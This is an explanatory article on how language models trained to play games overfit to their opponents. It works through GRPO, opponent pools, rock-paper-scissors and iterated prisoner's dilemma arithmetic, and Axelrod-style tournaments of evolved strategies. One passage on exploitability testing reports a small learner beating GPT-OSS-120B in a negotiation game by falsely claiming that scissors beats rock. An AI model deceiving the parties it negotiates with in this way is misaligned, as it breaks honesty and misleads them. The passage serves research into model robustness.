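# Training language-model game players against few opponents: exploiting the familiar and playing well against strangers

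## How game-playing language models are trained against opponents

A language model can learn a game by playing it many times against opponents, with a reward for winning or scoring well. In *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, learned a strategy game against one scripted bot. It lost its first four training games and won the next twenty. It then won 23 of 80 games against eight language models.

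Luna learned to counter the one kind of fighting unit the bot built, but the later opponents mostly built something else. Improvement against training opponents that does not carry over to others is called overfitting to opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) described this problem before there were language-model players. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, they found that the play of small neural networks came to depend on the habits of the partners they had trained with. The severity of overfitting depends on the opponent pool, which is the set of opponents a player meets in training and how often it meets each one.

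### Playing a game in text

A language model reads and writes text, so it needs a text version of the game's state and a way to give orders in text. In TextCraft, the model receives a written report at every step: its resources, its own units with their positions and health, the enemies in view, the last known positions of enemies out of view, and a map drawn in keyboard characters. It replies with orders in JSON, a text format that a program can read. In one recorded game, an order lists nine soldiers by identifier and gives (19, 12) as their target square. The next report shows them on their way there.

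In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on a repeated game with two possible moves, labelled A and B. They chose neutral labels because the game is famous, and a model might otherwise rely on what it had read about it. Some models write out their reasoning before they move. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a program extracts the move from the model's reply, and only the move affects the game.

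A player's policy is the probability it gives to each possible move in each situation. A language model's probabilities depend on its weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) and its prompt, and training can change either. Luna's training changed only the prompt. A stronger model read Luna's games and wrote a handbook of advice, which was added to the prompt. Reinforcement learning, the more common method, changes the weights.

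### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

The model plays a batch of games, and a program scores each one. An update then changes the model's weights to make the text it wrote in better-scoring games more probable and the text from worse-scoring games less probable. The model plays again with the new weights, and the process repeats for hundreds of rounds. Nobody tells the model which moves were good. In the games of Liu and colleagues, the only reward comes at the end (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and every move in a won game is reinforced equally, including blunders. Over enough games, blunders appear more often in losses than in wins, so the updates make them less probable overall.

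"Better-scoring" needs a standard of comparison. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes the standard from the model's own other attempts. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it to train a reasoning model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, 16 in their case, and each attempt receives an "advantage":

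advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model plays four games against the same opponent from the same starting position and scores 8, 6, 4 and 2. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes the moves of the first game much more likely, those of the second slightly more likely, and those of the other two less likely. GRPO also limits how much the objective can gain from changing the probabilities in one update, and it penalizes drift from a reference version of the model.

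A high score in a game may come from lucky cards. Piche and colleagues therefore gave all the games in a group the same random seed, so that differences in score came from the moves. They also compared each game with the average of the other games in its group, and left out the division. With this method, the four games above would get +4, +1.33, −1.33 and −4.

An attempt's advantage depends only on how its score compares with those of the model's other attempts. A score of 8 counts as good if the others did worse, and it counts just as much when it came from a blind spot of this one opponent as when it came from sound play. If all four attempts end with the same score, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that this happens with problems a model always solves or never solves, and that only the penalty term then changes the weights. So where the only reward is for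 winning, a model learns nothing from an opponent that it always beats or that always beats it.

### What the training maximises

Write u(π, o) for the average score of policy π against opponent o, and p(o) for the share of training games in which the player meets o. With n opponents in the pool, training pushes towards the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = p(o₁) · u(π, o₁) + p(o₂) · u(π, o₂) + … + p(oₙ) · u(π, oₙ)

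The algorithm of Lanctot and colleagues trains a learner on its average payoff over opponents drawn from a pool. Before each game, it draws an opponent from a distribution over the policies in the pool. The learner approaches a best response to this mixture, which is the policy that scores highest against it on average.

Suppose a player meets bot A in three quarters of its games and bot B in the rest. If it scores 4 against A and 2 against B, its objective value is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. Bot C is not in the pool, so its share is zero and the player's score against it does not affect the objective. Two players could therefore both reach 3.5 on the pool while one scores 4 against C and the other scores 0.

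The player may still do well against C. Some skills, such as giving legal orders or not wasting resources, help against nearly everybody, and so can habits from the language model's earlier training. But any such benefit is a by-product, and training reinforces a move that gains a little against A even if it would lose a lot against C.

Each opponent's share of the training games also matters for opponents inside the pool. An opponent that appears in one game out of a hundred contributes a hundredth of the objective, so a player can lose to it heavily with little effect on the total. Lanctot and colleagues kept every policy in their pool above a minimum share to guard against overfitting to a few of them.

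### Where the opponents come from

The opponent that needs the least compute is a scripted bot, a program that follows hand-written rules. It can move at random or search ahead. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, used a search program whose strength they set by the number of continuations it simulated before moving. Their base model, the small open model Qwen2-7B-Instruct, had a win rate of 57% against random play, 35% against the search program with 5 simulations and 5% with 1,000. With 1,000 simulations, the model made few winning moves to learn from.

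A frozen language model plays a richer game. It does not learn while the player trains against it, though it may react within a game. Liu and colleagues trained a player against a frozen Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a Google model, and the player's win rate rose from 0% at training step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. They interpret the rise as exploitation of a static opponent. That may be right, but the win rate would rise in the same way if the player had simply become better at the games, so distinguishing the two explanations requires results from outside this matchup.

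In self-play, the model plays against itself. Liu and colleagues' main method uses one set of weights for both sides, with a prompt that states which side the model is playing. Because the opponent improves along with the player, the player keeps both winning and losing, and so always has something to learn from. For the same reason, the win rate is useless as a measure of progress. Against a version 16 steps older, it stayed between 50.9% and 52.3% throughout training. The opponent also has the same blind spots as the player.

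A known fault of pure self-play is that the final player may do well against recent versions of itself but poorly against older ones. The usual remedy is to store past versions and use them as opponents. Piche and colleagues kept a buffer of earlier versions in their main method, and each game's opponent was equally likely to come from the buffer or use the current weights. But all these versions descend from one learner, so they will not include a style of play that it never tried.

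Finally, the opponent may be another learner with its own weights and reward. In independent learning, each player maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, each player's environment keeps changing, and many algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge.

Lanctot and colleagues showed that several of these schemes are the same algorithm with different weights on the opponent's policies. Putting all the weight on the opponent's current policy, which is still learning, gives independent learning. Putting it all on the last finished policy gives iterated best response, in which each new player is built to beat the one before. Weighting all the finished policies equally gives fictitious play, an old method for computing how to play a game.

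### Zero-sum games and social dilemmas

In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other side's loss. Tic-tac-toe is an example, and so is poker between two players. Cooperation has nothing to offer there. In a social dilemma each player gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. Piche and colleagues used the usual payoffs, with the row player's points first:

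| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more points in that round whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have gotten by both cooperating.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma the same two players meet for many rounds, ten in the experiments of Piche and colleagues, and a move can now change what the other player does later. Four strategies come up again and again:

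- Always-defect defects in every round, whatever the other player does.
- Always-cooperate cooperates in every round, whatever the other player does.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player's first defection, then defects for ever.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both reciprocal strategies, because whether they cooperate depends on whether the other player cooperated earlier. After the other player defects, tit-for-tat resumes cooperating as soon as that player does, while grim trigger never cooperates again. A player that has not yet defected cannot tell a pool of always-cooperate bots from a pool of grim triggers, although the two pools reward very different policies.

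### Three tests of robustness

A high score against the training pool shows that training worked, but not that the player is robust. Researchers measure robustness in three ways that are easy to confuse.

One measure of a player is its average score against held-out opponents, which it never met in training. Another is its worst score in a set of opponents, which can reveal heavy losses that the average hides. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports results for a language model trained with an offline form of GRPO on a repeated game between a hider and a seeker, against nine algorithms and GPT-5.4. At the last checkpoint the model, playing as hider, averaged about +2.4 points per 50-round match over the ten opponents. It gained 33.4 points a match against one simple algorithm, and without that opponent its average falls to −1.0. Against GPT-5.4 it lost 17.5 points a match.

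The third test measures exploitability, which is how much a player can lose to an opponent chosen or trained to beat it. Researchers freeze the player and train a new learner against it. Piche and colleagues did this to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI running at low reasoning effort, in a game where two players talk and then divide coins. A hand of rock, paper or scissors decides who values the coins more. After about 50 training steps, the much smaller learner began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, in some games by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. An ordinary set of test opponents would be unlikely to include one that tries this.

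If the new learner finds a way to beat the player, its winning margin is a lower bound on how exploitable the player is. Failing to find a way to win doesn't prove the player is unexploitable, since a different learner or a longer run might succeed. Piche and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that a worst-case guarantee is hard even to define for games that are not zero-sum.

A player can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests use different opponents. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of training recipes for a card game, the same recipe ranked first against each of four outside opponents (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models) but came near the bottom in a playoff among the trained players. Success against the outside opponents depended on coping with unfamiliar play, while success in the playoff depended on strength against well-trained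 rivals.

A robust strategy can also score poorly. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects earns at least 1 point a round, the highest minimum any strategy can guarantee, and no opponent can outscore it. Always defecting is perfectly robust by these two standards, but it forgoes the 3 points a round that the player could have earned by cooperating with a partner that reciprocates.

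## Why exploiting the opponents at hand pays: worked examples

Training can reward a player for always defecting, even though this gives up most of what cooperation could earn. Whether it does depends largely on the opponents in the pool, and in small games we can check with a few lines of arithmetic. We start with rock, paper, scissors, a zero-sum game, because it is the easiest example.

### A predictable opponent in a zero-sum game

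In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The only training opponent plays rock in half of its games, and paper and scissors in a quarter each. A player that always chooses paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always choosing rock averages 0, and always choosing scissors averages −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and training against this opponent makes the player more and more likely to choose it.

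The resulting player loses 1 point a game to anyone who always plays scissors. Choosing each move a third of the time averages 0 against every opponent, so nobody can exploit it. But paper averages a quarter of a point more against the training opponent, so training moves the player away from the even mix.

A player can compromise by choosing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. This gains about 0.17 points a game from the training opponent and loses at most 0.33 to anybody, which is two thirds of the gain and one third of the maximum loss from always choosing paper. Poker researchers have a general method for finding such compromises, called the restricted Nash response. They solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow its predicted strategy with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the player most. Setting p to 0 gives the unexploitable strategy,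 and setting it to 1 gives the pure best response. In the example above, p = 0.75 gives the mixture of paper and rock.

The trade-off between gain and exploitability can be much better in a larger game. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed these responses for Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. Against one opponent whose errors were large in total but spread over many decisions, the response at p = 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. The remaining 54% of the gain therefore came with 94% of the exploitability. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards that remaining gain without penalizing the added exploitability, because its objective counts only the score against the pool.

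### Opponents that do not react

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can do badly against strangers even when none of them is trying to beat it. In a ten-round match with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always-defect scores 14 points against tit-for-tat, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Against always-cooperate it scores 50. Against a player that moves at random, it gets 5 points half of the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 30 over the match.

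Tit-for-tat scores 30 against a copy of itself and 30 against always-cooperate, but averages 21.75 against the random player. It cooperates in the first round, which earns 1.5 on average. In each later round it copies the random player's previous move, so it cooperates half the time and earns 2.25 on average.

Tit-for-tat does worse there because its retaliation has no effect on a random player. Suppose an opponent cooperates in some round with probability x, regardless of earlier moves. Cooperating earns 3x points on average, while defecting earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, which is 1 + x more. Since the opponent's later moves do not depend on this one, defecting now does not lower later scores. Defecting in every round is therefore the best response to any opponent that does not react, including one that always cooperates.

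Adding more bots that follow fixed sequences of moves doesn't change the best response, even if every sequence is different. Always-defect is the best response to each bot, so it is also the best response to a pool of a thousand of them.

A pool that contains reciprocal players is different. Let a share q of the opponents play tit-for-tat and the rest always cooperate. Always-defect then averages

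14q + 50(1 − q) = 50 − 36q

while tit-for-tat averages 30 whatever q is. Always-defect does better as long as q is below 5/9. In other words, more than half of the pool can consist of opponents that punish defection, and defecting in every round still earns more than tit-for-tat.

Above 5/9, the pool rewards cooperation but not retaliation. A player that always cooperates scores 30 against both kinds of opponent, just as tit-for-tat does, so their training scores are identical. The two strategies play differently only when an opponent defects first. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat gets 9 points and always-cooperate gets 0.

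### A policy that probes its opponent

A player can do better in this pool by finding out which opponent it has. For example, a policy could defect in the first round and cooperate in the second. If the opponent defects in the second round, the policy treats this as retaliation and cooperates for the rest of the match. If the opponent cooperates, the policy treats the opponent as an unconditional cooperator and defects from then on.

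Against tit-for-tat, the probing policy earns 5, then 0, then 3 in each of the other eight rounds. Its total of 29 is one point less than tit-for-tat would earn. Against always-cooperate, it earns 5, then 3, then 5 in each of the other eight rounds, a total of 48. Its average in the mixed pool is 48 − 19q. That beats always-defect when q is above 2/17 and tit-for-tat when q is below 18/19, so it is the best of the three for most mixtures of the two opponents. With equal shares, it averages 38.5, against 32 for always-defect and 30 for tit-for-tat.

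Here is how the three do over ten rounds when the table also includes two opponents that were absent from the pool:

| | Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | Grim trigger | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 14 | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Probing policy | 29 | 48 | 5 | 1 |

Grim trigger responds to the probing policy's opening defection by defecting in every later round. After the second round, the probing policy misclassifies grim trigger as tit-for-tat and cooperates for the remaining eight rounds. It scores 5 points against grim trigger, while tit-for-tat scores 30. It makes the same mistake against always-defect and scores 1 point.

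The probing policy overfits even though it adapts its play to what its opponent does. In training, it identifies the opponent correctly every time. But it has learned that opponents who defect in round two will forgive a defection, which is true only of the opponents in the training pool.

Better inference recovers only part of the lost score. Suppose the policy defects from the fourth round on if its second-round cooperation isn't returned. It then scores 12 against grim trigger, still 18 points behind tit-for-tat, because its first-round defection ended any chance of cooperation. To avoid that loss, a player would have to know about grim trigger before its first move.

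*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test scenarios for groups of learning agents, includes a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players gather resources that stand for cooperation or defection and then meet. The guide to the scenarios notes that a player may want to find out whether its partner is exploitable, but warns that a grim reciprocator would then defect for the rest of the episode. In one scenario, the partner tolerates a single defection, so a player would gain by defecting once. The guide still recommends plain cooperation, because the player cannot know in advance that its partner is tolerant.

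Training can teach the same caution if grim trigger is common enough in the pool. If tit-for-tat and always-cooperate split the remaining games equally, the probing policy scores higher on average than tit-for-tat until grim trigger takes slightly more than a quarter of all games, and lower beyond that share.

### Two learners that do not yet reciprocate

So far the opponents have been fixed. When two players learn from each other, whether either gains by defecting depends on how the other currently responds to defection.

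Let x be the chance that the partner cooperates now. Let r be the drop in its chance of cooperating in the next round if the player defects now instead of cooperating. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, and a partner that ignores what the player does has r = 0. Let d be the discount factor, which is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now.

Defecting now gains 1 + x, by the same sum as before. If the player will cooperate in the next round, the loss there is 3 points times the drop in the partner's cooperation, discounted by d. So defection pays whenever

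1 + x > 3dr

This assumes a partner that reacts only to the player's last move, so that the effect of one defection ends after one round.

Imagine two partners that are kind but do not reciprocate. Each cooperates nine times out of ten, whatever the other did. With r = 0 the right-hand side is zero, and defecting is worth 1.9 points more than cooperating. Training makes it more probable for both players. The table follows them down, still with r = 0:

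| Chance that each cooperates | Average for cooperating now | Average for defecting now | Average score of each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |

At every stage, defecting earns each player more than cooperating would, yet both earn less than they did at the stage before. Neither learner misjudges its own situation, but each treats the other's behaviour as fixed. Because both do this, both behave worse over time.

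The drift reverses only if the partner's cooperation depends strongly on the player's. When the partner is almost certain to cooperate (x close to 1), defecting gains about 2 points, so cooperation holds only if dr is above 2/3. When the partner almost never cooperates, defecting still gains about 1 point, so dr must exceed 1/3. Reciprocity (r) is also unlikely to grow by itself at the start. While neither player responds to the other, defection earns more whether the partner has just cooperated or defected, so training lowers cooperation in both situations.

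Piche and colleagues observed that independently trained language models also start out cooperative and end up defecting. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) shows that learning does not always end this way. It studies a simple learner that estimates the long-term value of each move after each possible previous round. If the players move at random while the estimates form, always-defect is the only stable outcome, in line with the case of r = 0. But the paper also proves that a learner can switch from always-defect to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov if its initial estimates are optimistic enough. Pavlov cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move, and otherwise defects.

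That escape depends on the payoffs. Pavlov is stable only if the discount factor d exceeds the extra gain from a defection (5 − 3) divided by the loss from mutual defection (3 − 1). Here that ratio is 1, so no d below 1 meets the condition. Grim trigger is easier to sustain. A defection against it gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation holds for any d above 1/2. Cooperation is therefore possible at these payoffs, but a pair of learners has to acquire strong retaliation before it can maintain it.

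A learner may also lose retaliation after acquiring it. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) models learners that choose among always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat. Only always-defect is strictly the best reply to itself, since always-cooperate does as well against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does. Yet the learners did not always settle on always-defect. They could stay cooperative if they gave less weight to observations from the distant past, and they could cycle between cooperation and defection when they judged the opponent from small samples of its moves.

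### Rewards for rank instead of points

All these calculations assume that the reward is the player's own points. Many games reward winning instead, and rewarding winning makes the prisoner's dilemma a different problem.

No opponent can outscore always-defect in a two-player match, because each round ends either 5 to 0 in its favour or level at 1 each. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. Whenever it takes 5 points from a cooperating opponent, the opponent has already taken 5 from it. It can trail by at most one such round, as in its 9 to 14 defeat by always-defect. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, proved more generally that in any symmetric game with two players and two moves, tit-for-tat falls behind by at most the largest difference in payoff that one round can produce.

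Such a deficit hardly matters over a long game, so *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) counts tit-for-tat among the strategies that can be both good partners and unbeatable rivals, provided nobody makes errors. But if the reward depends on who has more points at the end, 9 to 14 counts as a full loss.

A draw at 30 points each is also worth no more than a draw at 10 each. Duersch and colleagues call the game played for score differences the relative payoff game and point out that it is zero-sum by construction. Rewarding the win therefore removes the social dilemma and the only reason to cooperate. *Melting Pot 2.0* and the experiments of Piche and colleagues score players by their points. In *Skill Issue* (2026), a test of language models in several languages, the player with the higher total wins a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here.

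Points and wins can rank the same players in nearly opposite orders. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament of 176 strategies. Always-defect won about 162 of its 175 matches, and tit-for-tat won none. None of the fifteen strategies with the most points was among the fifteen with the most wins.

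With three players, defecting is no longer so clearly the way to rank higher. Suppose each player chooses separately toward each of the others, as in the competition that *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes, and two tit-for-tat players meet one defector. After n rounds, each tit-for-tat player has 3n points from the other tit-for-tat player and n − 1 from the defector, or 4n − 1 in all. The defector has 5 + (n − 1) from each of them, or 2n + 8 in all. The defector leads by 16 to 15 after four rounds, but trails by 18 to 19 after five and by 28 to 39 after ten.

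The reciprocators win because they can punish the defector and go on cooperating with each other. A single reciprocator loses this advantage. One tit-for-tat player against two defectors ends with 18 points after ten rounds, while the defectors have 24 each. Two players that always cooperate lose to a defector by a wider margin, with 30 points each to its 100. So even under a reward for rank, which strategy earns a learner the most reward depends on who else is in the pool.

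### A known last round

If both players know that round ten is the last, their moves in it can't affect later play, and each earns more by defecting. Both will therefore defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, which leaves no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to round eight and so on back to the first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a formal proof for a related game, in which one player at a time decides whether to pay a cost to help another.

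The conclusion holds only if both players reason this way. Against an ordinary tit-for-tat opponent, the best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points, compared with 14 for always defecting. If the opponent also learns to reciprocate for nine rounds and then defect, defecting from round nine earns 30 points, while waiting until round ten earns 28. If each new player trains against the one before it, the first defection moves one round earlier each time.

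Whether a learner takes those steps depends on whether it can tell which round it is in. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on matches of exactly 100 rounds and treated this as close enough to an endless game for networks of that size. A language model, however, can read the round number in its prompt, such as "round 10 of 10".

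Language models differ widely in how they use a known game length. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, without training them on the games, in cooperation games that they knew would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, in more than half of the games through round nine, and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in about 57% of last rounds, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. Only Gemini clearly responded to the last round, and even its defection did not spread back to the beginning. Smaller models may not reason backward from the last round at all. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that no model in the study did so, although one with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end.

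Experimenters therefore have to report what information the prompt gave. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first version on this point. The prompts gave only the current round, never the length of the match. The models cooperated at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through all 15 rounds, which is consistent with theory for a game with no announced end. The first version had compared these rates with the backward-induction prediction, which made them look like a departure from theory.

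### Telling the four routes apart

Unreactive opponents, learners that do not yet reciprocate, rewards for rank and a known last round can each produce a player that defects in every round. The behavior is the same in each case, but the remedies differ, so it helps to identify the cause.

One useful experiment is to continue training against a frozen tit-for-tat opponent in two-player matches of ten rounds. With points as the reward, this favors cooperation, because cooperating throughout earns 30 points and defecting only in the last round earns 32, while constant defection earns 14. A player that switches to cooperation was defecting because of its earlier opponents, and the training records show whether those were fixed bots or other learners. If it cooperates until the last round and then defects, it has also learned when the match ends. With rank as the reward, training against the same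 opponent favors defection, because constant defection wins by 14 to 9 and full cooperation only draws.

The last round is the easiest of the four routes to deal with. If each match continues after every round with a fixed probability, no round is known to be the last, and that probability serves as the discount factor d. Against tit-for-tat, cooperation scores higher than defection once the probability is above 2/3, which corresponds to matches of more than three rounds on average. Random length does not address the other three routes. For example, a player that meets only opponents that don't react to its moves should defect however long the match lasts.

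## Prisoner's dilemma strategies trained against more than 170 opponents

A narrow pool of opponents can make permanent defection the best response, but a much broader pool might reward a better strategy. The players in the largest experiment on this in the prisoner's dilemma are lookup tables, simple state machines and very small neural networks, not language models. Most of their opponents are short, human-written programs. People have pitted such programs against each other since two computer tournaments around 1980.

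### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran both tournaments. For the one described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), he recruited programs mainly from experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the entry with the most points won. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500. Two players who cooperated in every round would each earn 600.

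The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that never defect first. They scored about 600 points against one another, so their order depended on the other seven opponents, mostly on two that Axelrod called kingmakers. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full scores. Against Downing, one of the kingmakers, tit-for-tat earned 597 points, while the other nice programs earned between 158 and 601. Without the matches against the two kingmakers, tit-for-tat's average falls to 490, the lowest of the eight.

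The tournament format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners play a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, and the runner-up in the original tournament won 30%.

The 62 entrants in Axelrod's second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), knew the results of the first. Match lengths now varied, so nobody could plan for the last round. Tit-for-tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%.

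Axelrod stressed that a program's success depends on the programs it meets, and this field suited tit-for-tat. Players cooperated in 75% of their moves. Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants had read about tit-for-tat and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The field was also less varied than its size suggests. Axelrod could account for 98% of the variation in programs' overall scores from their scores against just five of the others.

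### Searching for strategies that beat the library

Harper and colleagues took their opponents from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of programs from past tournaments and published papers. They did not write the new strategies by hand. They chose a general form with adjustable settings and let a search program look for settings that scored well. They used several forms:

- A lookup table gives a move for every situation that the player distinguishes. The most successful table used the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two. Six moves with two possibilities each make 64 situations.
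- A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, at most 16 here. The current state and the opponent's last move determine the player's next move and its next state, so the machine can keep track of events from many rounds ago.
- A neural network receives 17 numbers that describe the match so far, such as each side's total defections, and outputs a move. One hidden layer of five units was enough for a strong player.

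Some versions also involved chance. One kind of lookup table gives a probability of cooperating in each situation. A hidden Markov model is a state machine that moves between its states at random, with probabilities that the search sets.

An evolutionary algorithm with a population of 40 candidates trained most forms of strategy. In each generation it played every candidate against every training opponent many times, kept the ten best, and filled the other places with altered and recombined copies. By default it ran for 500 generations. A particle swarm algorithm trained the probabilistic lookup tables. It adjusts many candidate settings at once, moving each towards the best settings found so far.

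The objective has the same form as GRPO's, although neither method adjusts weights the way GRPO does. A candidate's score was its average payoff over the training opponents, so the search moved towards a best response to the library. When Harper and colleagues instead rewarded strategies for taking over a simulated population in which high scorers multiply, the search produced "handshake" strategies, which open with a fixed sequence of moves that their own copies recognise.

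### How the winners treat different opponents

Harper and colleagues ran the 176-strategy tournament 50,000 times, with 200 rounds in each match. Strategies trained for points took the first eleven places, led by the 64-entry lookup table with 2.955 points a round. DBS, the best human-designed program, scored 2.857. Tit-for-tat never won the tournament.

None of the leading strategies always defected. They generally did not defect first, so they cooperated with reciprocal players throughout and earned 3 points a round. They retaliated quickly when an opponent defected, and they exploited the weaker defectors. The lookup table outscored its opponent in about 48 of 175 matches, and the best state machine did so in about 57.

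The simplest of the trained players makes the mechanism visible. It looks only at the previous round, starts by cooperating, and then cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% |
| The player cooperated, the opponent defected | 52% |
| The player defected, the opponent cooperated | 0% |
| Both defected | 12% |

When an opponent defects, this player retaliates about half the time. Once it has retaliated, it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates. An opponent that defects once and then always cooperates therefore has a 48% chance of losing every remaining round 5 points to 0.

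Against always-cooperate, the same player cooperates for all 200 rounds. It earns 3 points a round instead of a possible 5 because it never defects and so never discovers that the opponent won't retaliate. A test defection would raise its score against that opponent, but the library also contains grim trigger and other programs that punish a first defection severely. Harper and colleagues suggest that these harsh retaliators may be why the search did not produce more exploitative strategies. This is consistent with the payoffs, since test defections lower a player's total score when the pool contains enough grim triggers.

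### Training with noise

In a noisy tournament, each move has a small chance of being flipped. A flipped move can greatly reduce the score of the player in the table above. If tit-for-tat defects by mistake while the two are cooperating, the player retaliates in 48% of cases, and both sides are then defecting two rounds after the mistake. From there, the player cooperates in only 12% of rounds.

Harper and colleagues trained some strategies with 5% noise and tested them with and without it. Two forms allow a direct comparison, in points per round:

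| | Tested without noise | Tested with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 16-state machine, trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine, trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Five-unit network, trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Five-unit network, trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |

Training with noise lowered scores by 0.03 to 0.05 points a round in clean matches and raised them by 0.12 to 0.14 in noisy ones. This is probably because two nice players in a clean match never leave mutual cooperation, so their matches give the search no information about how to respond once cooperation has broken down. Noise pushes every pair into such situations, so those responses affect the score.

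The benefit was uneven. A probabilistic lookup table trained with noise finished behind four players trained without it. DBS, a strategy designed to cope with accidental moves, beat all the trained strategies at 5% noise but did not win at 1%.

Knight and colleagues also replayed Axelrod's second tournament with 1% noise. Tit-for-tat fell from first place to 28th, and the program that had originally come 47th won. They note that the replay is a little unfair to the entrants, who had no reason to prepare for errors.

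### Thousands of random tournaments

A ranking from one tournament depends on which strategies entered. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, therefore ran about 45,600 tournaments with 195 strategies from the library. Each of 11,400 trials drew a random number of strategies, from 3 to 195, and a random match length of up to 200 rounds. These strategies played four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one in which each round had a fixed probability of being the last, and one with both noise and random endings. Where these probabilities applied, the main analysis kept only tournaments in which they were at most 10%, which left 1,150 tournaments with noise, 1,134 with random endings and 117 with both.

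Glynatsi and colleagues ranked strategies on a scale from 0 for the winner to 1 for last place. In standard tournaments, ten of the fifteen strategies with the best median ranks came from Harper and colleagues. The best of them, a hidden Markov model, had a median of 0.007. An early version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), reported a median of 0.34 for tit-for-tat.

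Only one strategy made the top fifteen in all four kinds of tournament: the 16-state machine trained with noise. The 64-entry lookup table, which ranked first in matches without noise, dropped out of the top fifteen whenever there was noise. The 16-state machine trained without noise had the best median when matches ended at random, so Glynatsi and colleagues go too far in concluding that only strategies trained with noise generalise well.

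Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from his tournaments: do not try to outscore the opponent, do not defect first, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and do not be too clever. Two of them still hold under certain conditions. Not defecting first still helps in long matches without noise. In standard tournaments, strategies that kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.5. Reciprocity also still helps, but Glynatsi and colleagues recommend quick retaliation in short matches and more generosity when there is noise.

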